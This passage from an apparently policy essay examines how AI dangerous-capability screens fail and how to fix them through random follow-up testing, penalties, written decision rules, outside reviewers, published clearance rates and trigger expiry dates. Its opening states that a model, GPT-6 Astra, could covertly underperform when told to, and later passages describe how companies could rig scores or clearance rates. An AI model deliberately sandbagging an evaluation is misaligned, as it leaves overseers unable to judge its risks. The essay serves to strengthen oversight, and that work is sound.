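A screen can appear to work well while clearing models that performed below their ability. This can happen by accident, for example through poor prompting, or because a model deliberately underperforms, as GPT-6 Astra could do covertly when told to. A company could also choose test conditions that keep a score just below the level that triggers further testing.

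Giving a few randomly chosen cleared models the full follow-up would help reveal such problems, provided that different people run it with better elicitation. In the running example, testing three of the 23 cleared models in each batch would cost $6 million and find a dangerous one only once in nearly a hundred batches, so the main use of these tests is to check the first-stage scores. Evaluators should also investigate any model that does much better in everyday use than on the benchmarks.

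Random tests would do less to deter deliberate cheating. Suppose a company could avoid a $2 million follow-up and an $80 million delay by rigging a score. If evaluators test three of every 23 cleared models and always detect rigging, the company gets away with it 20 times for every three times it is caught. To make cheating unprofitable, the penalty would have to exceed about $550 million (82 × 20/3), far more than California's fine. A ban on releasing the model might come closer to that amount.

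### Decision rules, reviewers and clearance rates

Written decision rules are the most direct remedy for triggers that get moved and findings that get ignored. A rule should state the test conditions as well as the score, name the person who decides, and cover missing or unclear results. The EPA's backlog of chemicals shows that a rule also needs a deadline and a consequence if the assessor misses it. No rule can foresee everything, so someone must be able to make exceptions. A developer could freely allow exceptions that add testing but require a published explanation for any that reduce it.

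Outside reviewers can check whether the company applied its rules and whether the rules made sense. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture what CyberScoop calls "employee-like access" to its models, a considerable improvement on reading a finished report. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that in such reports Anthropic is still "choosing what to include and omit". Reviewers with access can look for what is missing if they are free to choose their own tests and publish their disagreements. If they check only that the company followed its procedure, they are likely to become part of the ritual Power described.

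Publishing clearance rates would take very little effort. Each year a developer could report how many models it screened, how many it flagged and cleared, and how often a finding changed a release, a safeguard or access to a model. One company's figures would be too small to prove much, but several years of figures from the whole industry might show whether clearance was automatic. Companies could manipulate the numbers, though. If regulators treated a 100% clearance rate as suspicious, a company could flag and restrict a minor model it never meant to release, just to lower its rate. Breaking down the figures by model capability would make this harder.

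### Expiry dates

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers decide from the start when they will revise or retire a benchmark. Developers could do the same with triggers by letting each one lapse unless someone outside the product team shows that it still works. An annual review would have been too slow for ARC-AGI-3, which lost most of its difficulty in eight months. A trigger could expire after six months, or sooner if it flags every model in two rounds in a row.

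An expiry date also gives the company a regular opportunity to choose a more convenient trigger. To prevent this, evaluators should run the old and new triggers side by side for one round and publish which models each would have flagged. More importantly, if the company has not justified a replacement by the expiry date, every new frontier model should go to the follow-up. Otherwise the company could get rid of its screen by letting the trigger lapse.
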